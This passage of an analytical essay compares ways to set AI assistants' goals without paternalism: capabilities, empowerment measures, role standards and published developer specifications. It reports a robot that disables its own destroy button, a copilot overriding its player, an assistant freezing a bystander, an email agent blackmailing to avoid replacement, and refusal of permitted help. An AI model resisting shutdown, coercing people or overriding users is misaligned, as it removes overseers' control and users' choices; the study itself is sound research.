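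If instead nobody can provide monitoring and the care home is full, Q* is empty, and she lives below the threshold because she has no alternative. To a visitor, her life might look the same as when she was turning down the care home, much as fasting can look like starving. London and Heidari regard her situation as a moral failing that society should put right. Condition 1 does not apply to her because it covers only people who have some real freedom to lose. They add, however, that others must at least not make her access to basic capabilities worse. A detector that made it safe for her to live alone again would be among the most significant benefits in the model.

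### Who chooses the list and the thresholds

Sen's definition refers to what people have "reason to value", which is not always what they do value, so someone has to decide which capabilities qualify. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, some philosophers treat Nussbaum's list as definitive, while Sen and others hold that no list is complete because any list should be open to revision. Without a list, every new option counts as a capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on a neutral definition, capabilities include being able to kill, to pollute, and to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid.

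Setting thresholds is no easier. In Nussbaum's theory, governments must secure a threshold level of all ten capabilities for every citizen, but Ratti and Graves observe that this level is unclear. London and Heidari let the threshold vary with a person's characteristics, since someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach the usual minimum however much help she gets. This is sensible, but somebody must then decide how far to lower the threshold. A designer who lowers it too far expects too little for the person, as people with adaptive preferences do for themselves.

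Choosing a list is not yet paternalism in the sense of interfering with someone's choice. If a city provides a care home and the woman never moves in, nobody has overruled her. But a list becomes paternalistic once people promote functionings instead of capabilities, for instance by moving her into the home. Capability theorists usually say that this will be the exception. *Capability Paternalism* (Claassen, 2014) examined what Nussbaum says about the exceptions and derived five categories of cases in which a capability theory can hardly avoid promoting functionings.

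Paternalism is hard to avoid partly because capabilities need upkeep. A child who never goes to school will not be able to read as an adult, so a government that cares about adults' capabilities has a reason to make children attend. The same reasoning can apply to adults. If the woman stops walking, she will lose the strength to live alone. If the diner eats cake every day after a diabetes diagnosis, she may lose capabilities that matter much more than choosing her lunch. An assistant that aimed to protect their capabilities ten years from now would have a reason to nag the woman and to refuse the diner.

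London and Heidari avoid this consequence by assuming competent adults and modelling a person's freedom only at the time of the interaction. They acknowledge that the choice of time span is ethically significant. It may be the most important choice a designer makes with such a target, because a short span lets people use up their future freedom, while a long one gives the assistant a reason to interfere with almost any unhealthy habit.

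*Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (2014) traces the difficulty to a conflict between two aims. Capability theorists want to avoid paternalism, which is a reason to care about capabilities and let each person choose their functionings. They also want to avoid fetishism, which is a reason to care about functionings. Fetishism here means valuing options for their own sake when what matters is the life people lead with them. The article examines three accounts of how capabilities and functionings are related and concludes that only a fourth would remove every trace of paternalism. This fourth account holds that freedom has value regardless of what it is the freedom to do.

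A designer who took that route would no longer need to defend a list, but she would lose the main reason for saying that a safe home matters more than a second brand of washing liquid. London and Heidari defend the list better, by arguing that it contains only what people need to pursue almost any plan. That defence works well for life, health and practical reason, which nearly every plan requires, but less well for play or relations with other species, which many people could do without.

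Even when everybody accepts the list, setting priorities raises the same problem. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) gives the example of a town choosing between a swimming pool and a bus line, which needs some measure of how much capability each would add. The paper also notes that one person's gain can be another's loss. The woman's freedom to live alone may take away her daughter's freedom to accept a job abroad. London and Heidari leave such conflicts to a theory of justice. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly ask whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define human flourishing, and leave the answer to future research.

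### Who works out the life plan

Condition 2 and the definition of assistance both depend on v, so a system that applied them would need to know the person's goals and how well each way of living serves them. It would also have to separate v from u. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) raise this objection to London and Heidari's model, saying that it requires a deep understanding of meaning and that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile. They prefer a measure of empowerment, which counts what people can bring about, whether or not they want it.

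Small errors in v can reverse what the model permits. Suppose the children, or an assistant advising them, decide that their mother's wish to live alone is mostly habit, and so score living alone at 6 for independence instead of 9. Monitored living, at (6, 5), now beats it. Living alone drops out of M, and the children may take it away without breaking either condition, even though nothing about the house or her health has changed. The company that sells the monitoring system would have a financial reason to prefer the lower score.

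The person's own account of her goals may not settle the matter either, because life plans can adapt as well as everyday preferences. Suppose that years of hearing she is a burden have led the woman to give up on independence, and that she now sincerely scores living alone at (2, 4), below the care home at (2, 6). Her children could then remove the option of living alone without failing Condition 2, even though they talked her out of valuing it. London and Heidari treat v as fixed and leave changes in it to later work. Only the basic thresholds are independent of what she has learned to expect, so their model doesn't detect an adaptation that leaves her with a safe home.

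The defenders' best reply is that adding options requires much less knowledge of v than removing them does. Suppose the children are wrong about the detector: she feels slightly watched by it, and its true score is (8, 5). If it is optional, it still counts as assistance, because it beats monitored living and she can go on living alone without it. If they force it on her in place of living alone, it fails Condition 2. A designer who is unsure what somebody values therefore has much better reason to add options than to remove them. This is an advantage over a system that must infer exactly what she wants before it can do anything useful.

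The advantage has limits, since money spent on one option can't be spent on another. An added option can also change what people depend on. London and Heidari warn that when someone relies on an AI system for something central to her life, faults in that system put her freedom at risk. If the woman stops ringing her neighbour every morning because she has a detector, and the detector then fails, she could be worse off than if she had never had it.

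### Using the approach for audits

Ratti and Graves apply capabilities without estimating each person's life plan. They propose that companies audit their AI tools by asking which conversion factors users must already have in order to benefit, and how the design takes those factors into account. Their main example is a widely used health-risk algorithm that rated Black patients as less ill than equally sick White patients. Its designers had used health care spending as a proxy for need, but spending reflects need only for people who can get care, which depends on things like insurance, a stable income and a nearby clinic.

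They also describe an imaginary company that wants to deliver healthy meals to people with diabetes and uses an AI tool to select patients from their medical records. The developers first document how they built the tool. Software then flags the passages where their choices touch on conversion factors, and auditors trained in ethics or social science examine them. In one passage, the auditors might find an assumption that every patient has a freezer and a microwave, which would exclude people in insecure housing. In another, they might find that the team discarded scanned records because they contained too many errors, although those records may come from poorer areas. The auditors and developers then meet to discuss changes to the design.

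The procedure is practical, and the health-risk case shows that the kind of failure it looks for does happen. It also fits the anti-paternalist side of the capability approach. Ratti and Graves point out that adults generally choose what they eat, so delivering good meals would be ineffective without attending to people's ability to pursue their own health goals. But the auditors still take the list of capabilities from Nussbaum, and such an audit can show whether a tool reaches the people it is for without showing whether they want what it offers. The meal company is hypothetical, so it illustrates the method but does not test it.

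### Whether a system could learn such a target

London and Heidari intend their model to give AI developers and ethicists a common vocabulary, and they say it is not currently meant for automation. They acknowledge that, because its notation is formal, people may be tempted to turn it into code that checks compliance, and they expect serious ethical and technical problems with doing so. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, nevertheless classes their work with attempts to build ethical commitments into the structure of AI systems. This is partly justified, because they want the model to guide design from the start, but guiding designers is different from serving as a system's objective.

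This restriction partly addresses the complaint about inferring v, because a family or design team using the model can ask the woman about her goals, and she can dispute the scores they give her. But it also leaves the designer's dilemma unresolved for an assistant that has to act without such a conversation each time.

A learned objective would face another problem, because a reward function has to rank options that v leaves unranked. Suppose an assistant could arrange for the woman to have either the fall detector, at (9, 5), or regular lifts to her daughter's house, at (8, 6). Both count as assistance, and v ranks neither above the other. A designer could treat the two conditions as limits on the assistant and have it ask the woman which remaining option she wants. She would then make the choice, but the assistant would still need to estimate v to know where the limits lie.

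Nobody appears to have trained a system on the full target, with a list of basic capabilities, thresholds and a model of each person's life plan. The closest work seems to be a small simulation in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They trained a robot in a grid world to increase a simulated person's power to reach many possible goals. A locked door stood between the person and the square they wanted to reach, and the robot did not know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The robot's objective resembles a measure of Q, with no equivalent of Q* or M. It needs no list or life plan because it treats every open square as a possible goal, so being able to reach an empty corner counts in the same way as being able to reach the square the person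 wants.

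## Empowerment targets: keeping options open without inferring goals

Heitzig and Potham's key-fetching robot is one of several attempts to help people without inferring what they want. In all of them, the assistant is meant to increase a person's ability to reach whatever goals they turn out to have. This seems to avoid paternalism, because the assistant has no view about which goals the person should pursue. It also seems to avoid the main risk of reward learning, which is inferring the wrong goal.

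### Measuring empowerment in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its future. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the state of the world a fixed number of steps later:

E = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the future state S before learning the person's actions A, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose between actions. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities.

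In a deterministic world, actions determine the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach.

Suppose an older woman can walk to any of the eight rooms in her house. Her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If her children lock the four upstairs rooms because they are afraid she will fall, it drops to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would unlock the rooms, even if it did not know what she uses them for.

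Now suppose the assistant opens eight cupboards, each just big enough to stand in. She can reach sixteen places instead of eight, which raises her score from 3 bits to 4, but she has gained nothing she cares about. The assistant could also lock the upstairs rooms, including the only bathroom, and her score would still be higher than before, because the four remaining rooms and eight cupboards give log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits.

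Unreliable actions lower her empowerment. If she chooses between two rooms and ends up in the wrong one 10% of the time, she has about 0.53 bits instead of 1. If she ends up in the wrong one half the time, she has 0 bits.

### Experiments with simulated and real users

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) ran what they believed was the first successful test of the idea with real users. They began with a simulated person at the centre of a grid, surrounded by four blocks too heavy for the person to move. The assistant could move the blocks but was not told which goal the person was trying to reach. A second assistant, used for comparison, inferred the goal by updating the probability of each candidate after every step the person took.

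When the goal-inferring assistant had only two candidate goals and one was right, the person always reached the goal, in 2.6 steps on average. With the empowerment assistant, the person also always reached the goal, but took 4.8 steps. The success rate with the goal-inferring assistant fell to 50% when it had to consider every square, and to 55% when neither of its two candidates was the true goal. Sometimes this assistant moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both were stuck.

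Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They shared the controls with a software copilot that couldn't see the flags. One version of the copilot earned a reward for successful landings, and the other also earned a small bonus for empowerment. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the bonus measured how widely ten random simulated flights would spread from the current position. Players landed 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% with it. The copilot with the bonus had learned to steady the craft, which helps wherever the player wants to land. But when the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

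*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) used a measure that works better in complicated settings. This measure, effective empowerment, is the information a person's actions carry about future states given how that person actually behaves, rather than the most they could carry. A neural network learns to predict future states with and without knowing the person's current action, and the difference between the predictions gives the estimate. On harder versions of the block task, this method clearly outperformed Du's, which did worse than an assistant acting at random.

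They also tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook. In the most cramped of three kitchens, their assistant scored 91, compared with 69 for one that acted at random, 39 for one that inferred the cook's reward, and 5 for Du's method. Its lead over random action was smaller in the other two kitchens (72 against 59, and 8.4 against 6.0). The result is only weak evidence against reward inference in general, because the version they tested did no better than random action in two of the three kitchens.

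Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward of a noisily rational person. But that average weights all possible reward functions equally, so the result guarantees little for someone with a specific goal, such as a woman who mainly wants to get to her bathroom.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied empowerment to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Typing a predictable line gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the researchers trained an assistant to complete predictable text and stop where the next words became hard to predict, leaving that decision to the programmer. In a study of 18 people, 78% preferred it to an untrained version that made suggestions of up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text).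 Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the other version, and deleted less of what they accepted. Its suggestions were also about half as long, so part of the preference may have been for brevity. The method uses predictability only as a rough upper limit on empowerment and never counts the programs someone could write.

### Heitzig and Potham's measure of power

Heitzig and Potham argue that power is an ability to reach goals, which a measure of information captures only indirectly. For each possible goal g, their robot estimates V(g), the probability that a person who had that goal would achieve it. The person's power in bits is

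W = log₂ [V(g₁)^ζ + V(g₂)^ζ + …]

They set ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. If the woman is certain to reach whichever of eight rooms she chooses, the sum is 8 and she has 3 bits, as before. If her chance is only 50%, each room adds 0.25, the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit.

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. One axiom is that adding a goal the person cannot reach leaves their power unchanged, and another is that power in two unconnected situations adds up. The axioms require ζ to be greater than 1 but do not fix it at 2. The new version also gives a goal less weight the longer it takes to reach.

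Because V depends on how people actually behave, it allows for their mistakes. Suppose a diner is noisily rational with β = 2, and the dish she wants is worth 1 to her and every other dish 0. From a menu of six she picks the right dish 60% of the time, and her power is about 1.1 bits. From a menu of thirty she picks it 20% of the time, and her power falls to 0.3 bits. A robot that maximised her power would therefore show her about six dishes. This may be kind, but it means judging that she chooses too badly to be given the full menu, and Cholbi ranks hiding an option as the worst kind of interference.

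The robot also has a reason to check orders. Suppose the diner makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of getting her lunch by 1%. If the robot acts on her first order, V is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, V is 0.96, and a second confirmation lowers it slightly. It therefore asks once and then orders the cake. The 2025 version recommended asking twice because it left out part of the loss from delay.

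When several people are involved, the robot tries to minimise the sum of 1/N, where N is each person's effective number of options (2 to the power W). If the woman has two options and her daughter has eight, the sum is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. Giving the woman two more options would lower the sum to 0.375, while giving the daughter two more would lower it only to 0.6, so the robot helps the woman first.

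Taking away the woman's second option would raise her term from 1/2 to 1. No gain to one relative who already has two options could offset this, since that relative's term is only 1/2. But if two such relatives each went from two options to five, the total would fall from 1.5 to 1.4, even though the woman would have only one option left. A designer can prevent this by using 1/N^ξ with a larger ξ, but protecting one person against gains to a million others requires a ξ of about 20.

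These results about menus, confirmation and inequality come from calculation. The agent that fetched the key had only one simulated person to help, and the 2026 paper leaves further experiments to a companion paper.

### When the robot protects options against their owner

Two of Heitzig and Potham's calculations show that ignoring people's goals does not prevent paternalism. In the first, a robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill is an extra option, but using it removes almost all the others. If the person has about 100 options and the robot gives the future nearly as much weight as the present, it provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at any step is below one in a million. Most people would approve of this caution. Still, it is hard paternalism, because the robot tries to preserve people's options by withholding the pill more firmly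 the more likely they are to want it, however carefully they have thought about it.

In the second calculation, the robot can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people who destroyed it would permanently lose its help. Suppose people have 100 options with the robot's help, and at each step there is a 1% chance that they will press each button they can use. The robot then disables the destroy button even if they would have nearly as many options without it. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that this is undesirable, since the robot does it only when doing so increases people's power as the formula measures it. But being able to get rid of an assistant is worth more than one option in a hundred. For example, a diner who wanted to go back to ordering her own lunch couldn't get rid of the software if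 it had calculated that she had more options with it.

### Which options count

As the cupboard example shows, counting options requires some judgement of which ones matter. Effective empowerment is one way to make that judgement. It ignores cupboards that the woman never enters, but it also ignores the upstairs rooms if she has given up going there. Her children could then lock those rooms without reducing her score, so the measure would no longer protect people whose preferences have adapted to their circumstances.

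Another reply is to weight goals by how likely people are to have them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that language models could supply typical human goals, and add in a later paper that the robot could update the weights as it learns about a particular person. If each cupboard had a weight of 0.01 and each room a weight of 1, opening all eight cupboards would add only about 0.01 bits.

The weights solve the cupboard problem, but they bring back the judgement that empowerment was meant to avoid. Weights based on statistics about people in general will give little value to a darkroom that the woman loves, while basing them on her own behaviour means inferring her goals again. Combining goal inference with empowerment could still do better than either method alone. In Du's grid, an assistant that had put a block on the true goal could have freed the person by switching to empowerment.

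### People who want fewer options

People often give up options to get something they want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family who decide to have a child, which leaves them fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that prioritized keeping options open might discourage them from having the child, much as the copilot hovered instead of landing.

Heitzig and Potham's version has a partial answer, because keeping a commitment can itself be a goal. Suppose the diner might want either a month without dessert or a month with some. Without help, she can certainly have dessert, but if she tries to give it up, she succeeds only 20% of the time. Her power is log₂(1 + 0.04), or about 0.06 bits. If the assistant blocks desserts regardless of what she wants, only the month without them is possible, and she has 0 bits. If it offers a block she can switch on for the month, she can be certain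 of either kind of month and has 1 bit. The assistant therefore has good reason to offer the block but none to impose it.

Once she switches it on, however, only one outcome is possible, and an assistant that recalculated her power would have a reason to lift the block. The assistant can avoid this by binding itself beforehand. Heitzig and Potham prove that, under simplified conditions, their robot does at least as well by committing to its future behaviour in advance, because people can plan better when they know how it will act. This answers the objection for commitments that the assistant can offer in advance, but it helps less when people commit themselves without involving the assistant first, as when a family announces that they are having a baby.

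### Other people's options

Giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one simulated user on small grids shared with a bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant acting at random.

| What the assistant could do | Assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Assistant inferred the user's goal |
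|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, a bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user. Goal inference did more damage when the assistant was powerful. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. This favours empowerment as a way to help one person, but the bystander still lost out in more than a quarter of layouts under the best condition.

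An obvious fix is to count the bystander's options too. In 106 layouts where maximising the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander, an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment left the bystander better off in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham's formula would give more weight to whoever had less power. That rule is defensible, but it is a moral choice that the designer makes for both people.

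### Compared with capabilities

Empowerment is less informative than the capability approach because it treats very different kinds of options as interchangeable. London and Heidari's thresholds would rule out locking the only bathroom, since access to any number of cupboards cannot make up for falling below the minimum for bodily health.

On the other hand, empowerment is easier to compute. It requires only a model of which actions lead to which states, though Heitzig and Potham's version also requires a model of how people behave when they have a given goal. In a grid or a flight simulator, software already tracks the states.

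Elsewhere, a designer first has to decide what counts as a different state. If the woman can leave each of the eight cupboard doors open or shut, and the software treats every arrangement as different, her eight rooms become 8 × 2⁸ = 2,048 states and her empowerment rises from 3 bits to 11. The problem is worse in conversation. Someone who has come to rely on a chatbot's judgement can still type any message she likes, so a count of the messages open to her would show no loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found signs that real conversations with AI assistants can disempower users, though severe cases were rare.

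## Standards for the assistant's role, and what developers have written

Preferences, well-being, capabilities and empowerment are all facts about the person an assistant helps. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead propose that an AI system should meet the standards of its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. They think everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them. A waiter, for example, can do the job well without working out what would make each customer's life go best.

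### The case against preferentism

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject a view they call preferentism. They divide it into four claims and suggest a replacement for each. A utility function here is a rule that gives each outcome a number, much like a reward function.

| Preferentist claim | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|
| People act, roughly, to maximise a utility function that represents their preferences. | Models of people who have limited time and attention, and who may hold values they cannot rank against each other |
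| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems accordingly. | Systems with preferences that are coherent within a task but fit no single utility function, and systems that reason about preferences |
| A system is aligned with one person when it satisfies that person's preferences. | Standards for the task or role or, for a broad assistant, the ideal of a good assistant |
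| A system is aligned with many people when it satisfies their combined preferences. | Norms that people with different interests could agree on, with different norms for different systems |

The objection to the claim about behaviour is that people's mistakes follow patterns, such as overestimating small probabilities, while the noisily rational formula allows only for random error. A designer could add known biases to the model but might miss some. A system could instead learn biases and preferences together, but very different combinations of the two can fit the same behaviour. For example, a diner who prefers salad to cake and has β = 1 picks salad 73% of the time, as does a diner who prefers cake and has β = −1, meaning that she tends to choose what she likes least. The second explanation is absurd, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even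 favouring simpler explanations cannot rule out hypotheses of this kind.

People usually defend expected utility as a standard of rationality by arguing that anyone who departs from it can be led into a series of bad trades. The diner described earlier scored salad at her desk (3, 1) for health and company, and cake at a birthday party (1, 3). A party she has to leave early would score (1, 2). She ranks neither party against the salad, so she might swap the full party for the salad and then the salad for the shortened party, which is worse than what she started with. But she can avoid this without ranking everything, by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that expected utility theory places no limits on which preferences are acceptable, so a consistently cruel person can satisfy it.

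They argue against matching one person's preferences because those preferences change over time and conflict across contexts, so it is unclear what satisfying them would mean. They would therefore use reward learning only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. The diner may be happy to trade the price of lunch against the delivery time, but an assistant that ran her whole week would also have to trade her health against her friendships.

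Combining many people's preferences also gives those people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an office assistant orders one shared lunch by adding up everyone's scores. One colleague values pizza at 6 and curry at 5, and the others prefer curry by a total of 4 points. Curry wins if he reports his scores honestly, but he can get everyone pizza by reporting 10 and 0.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that current training methods wrongly treat a judgement about a particular norm as an overall preference. A rater who picks the more polite of two replies may not have picked the one she would want. This criticism does not rule out all learning from human feedback, since raters who follow written guidelines already apply something like the standards of a role.

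The paper covers so much ground that its authors call their arguments brief and don't claim to make a decisive case for any one thesis. People often endorse a rule that they would like to break today, such as stopping at a red light when the road is empty. A preferentist could reply that agreeing to a standard is just another preference, but a system that only added up wishes would miss the difference between endorsing a rule and wanting to follow it at the moment.

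### What a role permits

An assistant that corrects mistakes needs a standard to judge them by and permission to intervene, and a role can provide both. A doctor should tell a patient about the serious risks of a treatment even if the patient has not asked, because patients depend on doctors for such facts. The same role forbids the doctor from operating on a competent adult who refuses, however much good the operation would do, and the doctor can follow both rules without knowing the patient's life plan.

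What an assistant may do also depends on its job. A waiter who knows that a diner is allergic to hazelnuts should tell her if a dish contains them but shouldn't comment on her diet, though a dietician she has hired may. Neither may secretly swap her plate. An assistant that only orders her lunch is more like the waiter, unless she has set it up to help her lose weight.

The diner and the café would probably both agree in advance to allergy warnings. It is harder to say what people "could" agree to when nobody has asked them. If a designer imagines what well-informed people would accept, the test has the same weakness as informed preferences, because nobody can observe the result. Actual negotiation avoids that problem, but someone has to organise it and decide who takes part.

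### Thick models of value

People who negotiate a role need some way to record what they care about. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Gabriel and Heitzig, argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that preference orderings and plain text are both poor ways to do this.

Edelman and colleagues raise two familiar objections to preference orderings. An ordering leaves out people's reasons, and deciding which distorted choices to exclude requires a judgement from outside the preferences. Plain text can include reasons, but developers who write it often don't commit to an account of what a value is. Edelman and colleagues include the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, among such texts. They expect these texts to need constant patching when vague principles fail in new situations.

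They instead propose thick models of value, whose structure separates lasting values from other signals and records how values support each other. They compare this structure to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone writes. For example, the model might record that the diner values health in order to have energy for her evening runs. An assistant with this information would know that her usual reason for salad is weaker on a day when she isn't running. In their own example, someone asks an assistant about health, and it clarifies that the person means vitality and joy, where another system might have optimised for a long life.

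These models could make an assistant more paternalistic as well as better informed. Edelman and colleagues list tastes alongside fads and addictions as signals to separate from values, but taste may be most of what matters in choosing lunch. An assistant that classed the cake as a taste and the salad as a value would have a reason to overrule the diner. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, so developers rely mainly on text.

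### What OpenAI has written

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Its root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, rank highest, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers who build products on its models, instructions from users, and finally guidelines. The model can set a guideline aside based on context alone. For example, it can swear if someone asks it to talk like a realistic pirate. OpenAI prefers guidelines to stricter rules where possible, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". It acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the document.

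The October 2025 version lets models consider a user's long-term interests when deciding what to say. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may push back on a request that goes against the user's best interests but respects the user's final decision. The rules on action are stricter, and an agent must stay within the scope agreed with the user even when going beyond it seems better for the user. Under these rules, an assistant could warn the diner about her cake but could not send salad instead.

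OpenAI discourages moralising too. If someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI says the model should help and offer useful context without passing moral judgement. When a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, OpenAI rejects a reply that praises adoption, because its tone might alienate people with good reasons to choose a breeder.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a doctor's duty to warn is a root rule on imminent physical harm. If a user on a video call is working under scaffolding that looks likely to fall, the model should interrupt. If a cook walks away from a lit stove, the model should wait and speak up only once black smoke rises from the pan. If a user reports a stranger hanging around outside at night, the model should advise calling emergency services, but OpenAI considers it overstepping for the model to say that it is contacting the police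 itself.

The rules for people in crisis allow more interference. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The model should express concern and suggest a crisis line, without naming a shop. This withholds ordinary information for the user's own good, so it is paternalism on the three-part definition. It is soft paternalism if despair has made the choice less than voluntary. But the model could be wrong about why the user wants rope, since someone who has just lost their home might need it to tie furniture to a van. Wrongly suspecting a risk of suicide does little harm, while missing a real one could be fatal, which is a good reason to err on the side of concern.

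OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from those of adults. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should refuse to help teenagers with dangerous activities or with hiding harm, and should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in August 2026, adding guidance on how models should relate to teenagers. That month, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced that the company automatically places users in a teen version if its software estimates that they are under 18. Most people accept more paternalism towards children, but adults whom the software mistakes for minors will be subject to it too.

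### The same cases under another specification

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) adapted that constitution and other researchers' work into a specification for a training experiment. The specification is only indirect evidence of Anthropic's position, because they rewrote and added to what they borrowed, but it contains an unusually direct principle against paternalism.

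Under this principle, a model should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of determining what is good for them", since they have to live with the consequences. If a request carries risks the user may not have considered, the model should explain them and then respect the user's choice. It should not moralise unasked or withhold help to steer someone. It should serve users' long-term interests mainly by being honest with them. This includes giving frank assessments, because empty reassurance can leave someone worse off than no help at all.

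The table applies the principle to three of OpenAI's examples.

| Case | Reply that OpenAI recommends | What the principle from Zhang and colleagues implies |
|---|---|---|
| A user on a video call, apparently a beginner, asks how to use a chainsaw. | Suggests professional guidance and gives no instructions | Explain the dangers, then how to use it |
| After two nights without sleep, a user feels close to universal truths and wants a flight to Iceland tomorrow. | Encourages rest and a talk with a professional or loved one, and gives no flights | Point out the risks, then search for flights |
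| A user is unsure about a partner and asks whether to break up. | Leaves the decision to the user and asks what has changed | Leave the decision to the user, but give a frank opinion if there is enough to go on |

OpenAI favors referring the user to a professional in the chainsaw case because of the danger and the skill required, but considers the same referral unhelpful when a user asks about their grip on a kitchen knife. The distinction is sensible, although someone who is going to start the saw anyway would be safer with instructions.

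The two texts differ most on the Iceland case. The chapter on helpfulness that contains Zhang and colleagues' principle has no exception for mania, though it lets other considerations outweigh helpfulness when a conflict is real and reasonably likely. If the user is manic, OpenAI's reply is easier to defend, because the user may not take in a warning. This resembles London and Heidari's condition that the helper cannot inform the person in time. But two sleepless nights and an excited message are weak evidence of mania. Finding a refundable fare and suggesting a night's sleep before booking would respect the user more and risk little. The helpfulness chapter also has no separate rule for minors, so a model that followed it literally would treat a 15-year-old as an intelligent adult.

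### How a written principle enters training

Zhang and colleagues, of Apple and Johns Hopkins University, designed their method to let a model train itself from a specification. They used the language model Qwen 3.6-27B for every step. The model first wrote 935 scenarios that stress-tested the specification's principles. It then turned them into pairs of test prompts that differed in one fact that changed the right answer, and wrote a grading checklist for each prompt. It checked that its sample answers fitted the checklists, that the checklists agreed with the specification, and that the tasks were hard enough for at least one of its own attempts to fail. This produced 14,274 prompts.

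A pair about paternalism might have the diner order hazelnut cake twice, once with an allergy on file and once without. The checklist for the first prompt could require the model to mention the hazelnuts, ask whether she still wants the cake, accept her answer, and leave her diet out of it. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

R = (share of checklist items met) × (share of specification sections met)

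If the model warns the allergic diner and then lectures her about sugar, its reply meets three of the four checklist items and seven of the eight sections, so it scores 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.66. A reply that only warns her scores 1, so training makes replies like that more likely. Zhang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning. They had the model write 16 answers to each prompt with the specification in view, kept the answers that met every section, and trained the model on the one that scored best on the checklist.

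Fine-tuning changed behaviour well beyond the training prompts. In a simulation where the model acts as an email agent that is about to be replaced, the rate of unethical actions such as blackmail fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the specification's chapter on helpfulness, the model scored 66.8 on harmless tasks, compared with 76.7 with the chapter and 76.6 before fine-tuning. None of their benchmarks measured paternalism. The closest was a test of needless refusals, on which the model refused only 1.2% of the time even before fine-tuning.

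### Who writes the role and who interprets it

The most obvious objection to these documents is that a company writes them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to agree on an assistant's standards, whereas OpenAI decides the standards for its own models. One of its stated goals is to protect itself from legal and reputational harm, which may help explain why its model refers a chainsaw user to a professional. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company, so they should not push an upgrade on someone who is short of money. But developers who build on its models have more freedom. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant steers customers towards the shop's own products, and a salad chain could instruct a lunch assistant to do the same.

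OpenAI has several replies. It publishes the document so that people can criticise it, and it made some changes in 2025 after gathering public input. It also expects developers who impose overly restrictive rules to lose customers. In March 2026, OpenAI said it wants models to follow its chain of command and not to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. These measures limit what a model can impose on users, and publication lets outsiders hold the company to what it has written. But consultation falls well short of agreement, since the people consulted cannot veto anything.

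Edelman and colleagues raise a related worry about the companies' incentives. A company can reduce a user's wish for meaningful connection to a count of daily active users, and the market can reduce it to quarterly revenue. If the company wrote the model's role with that count in mind, the model could follow the role perfectly and still serve the wrong goal.

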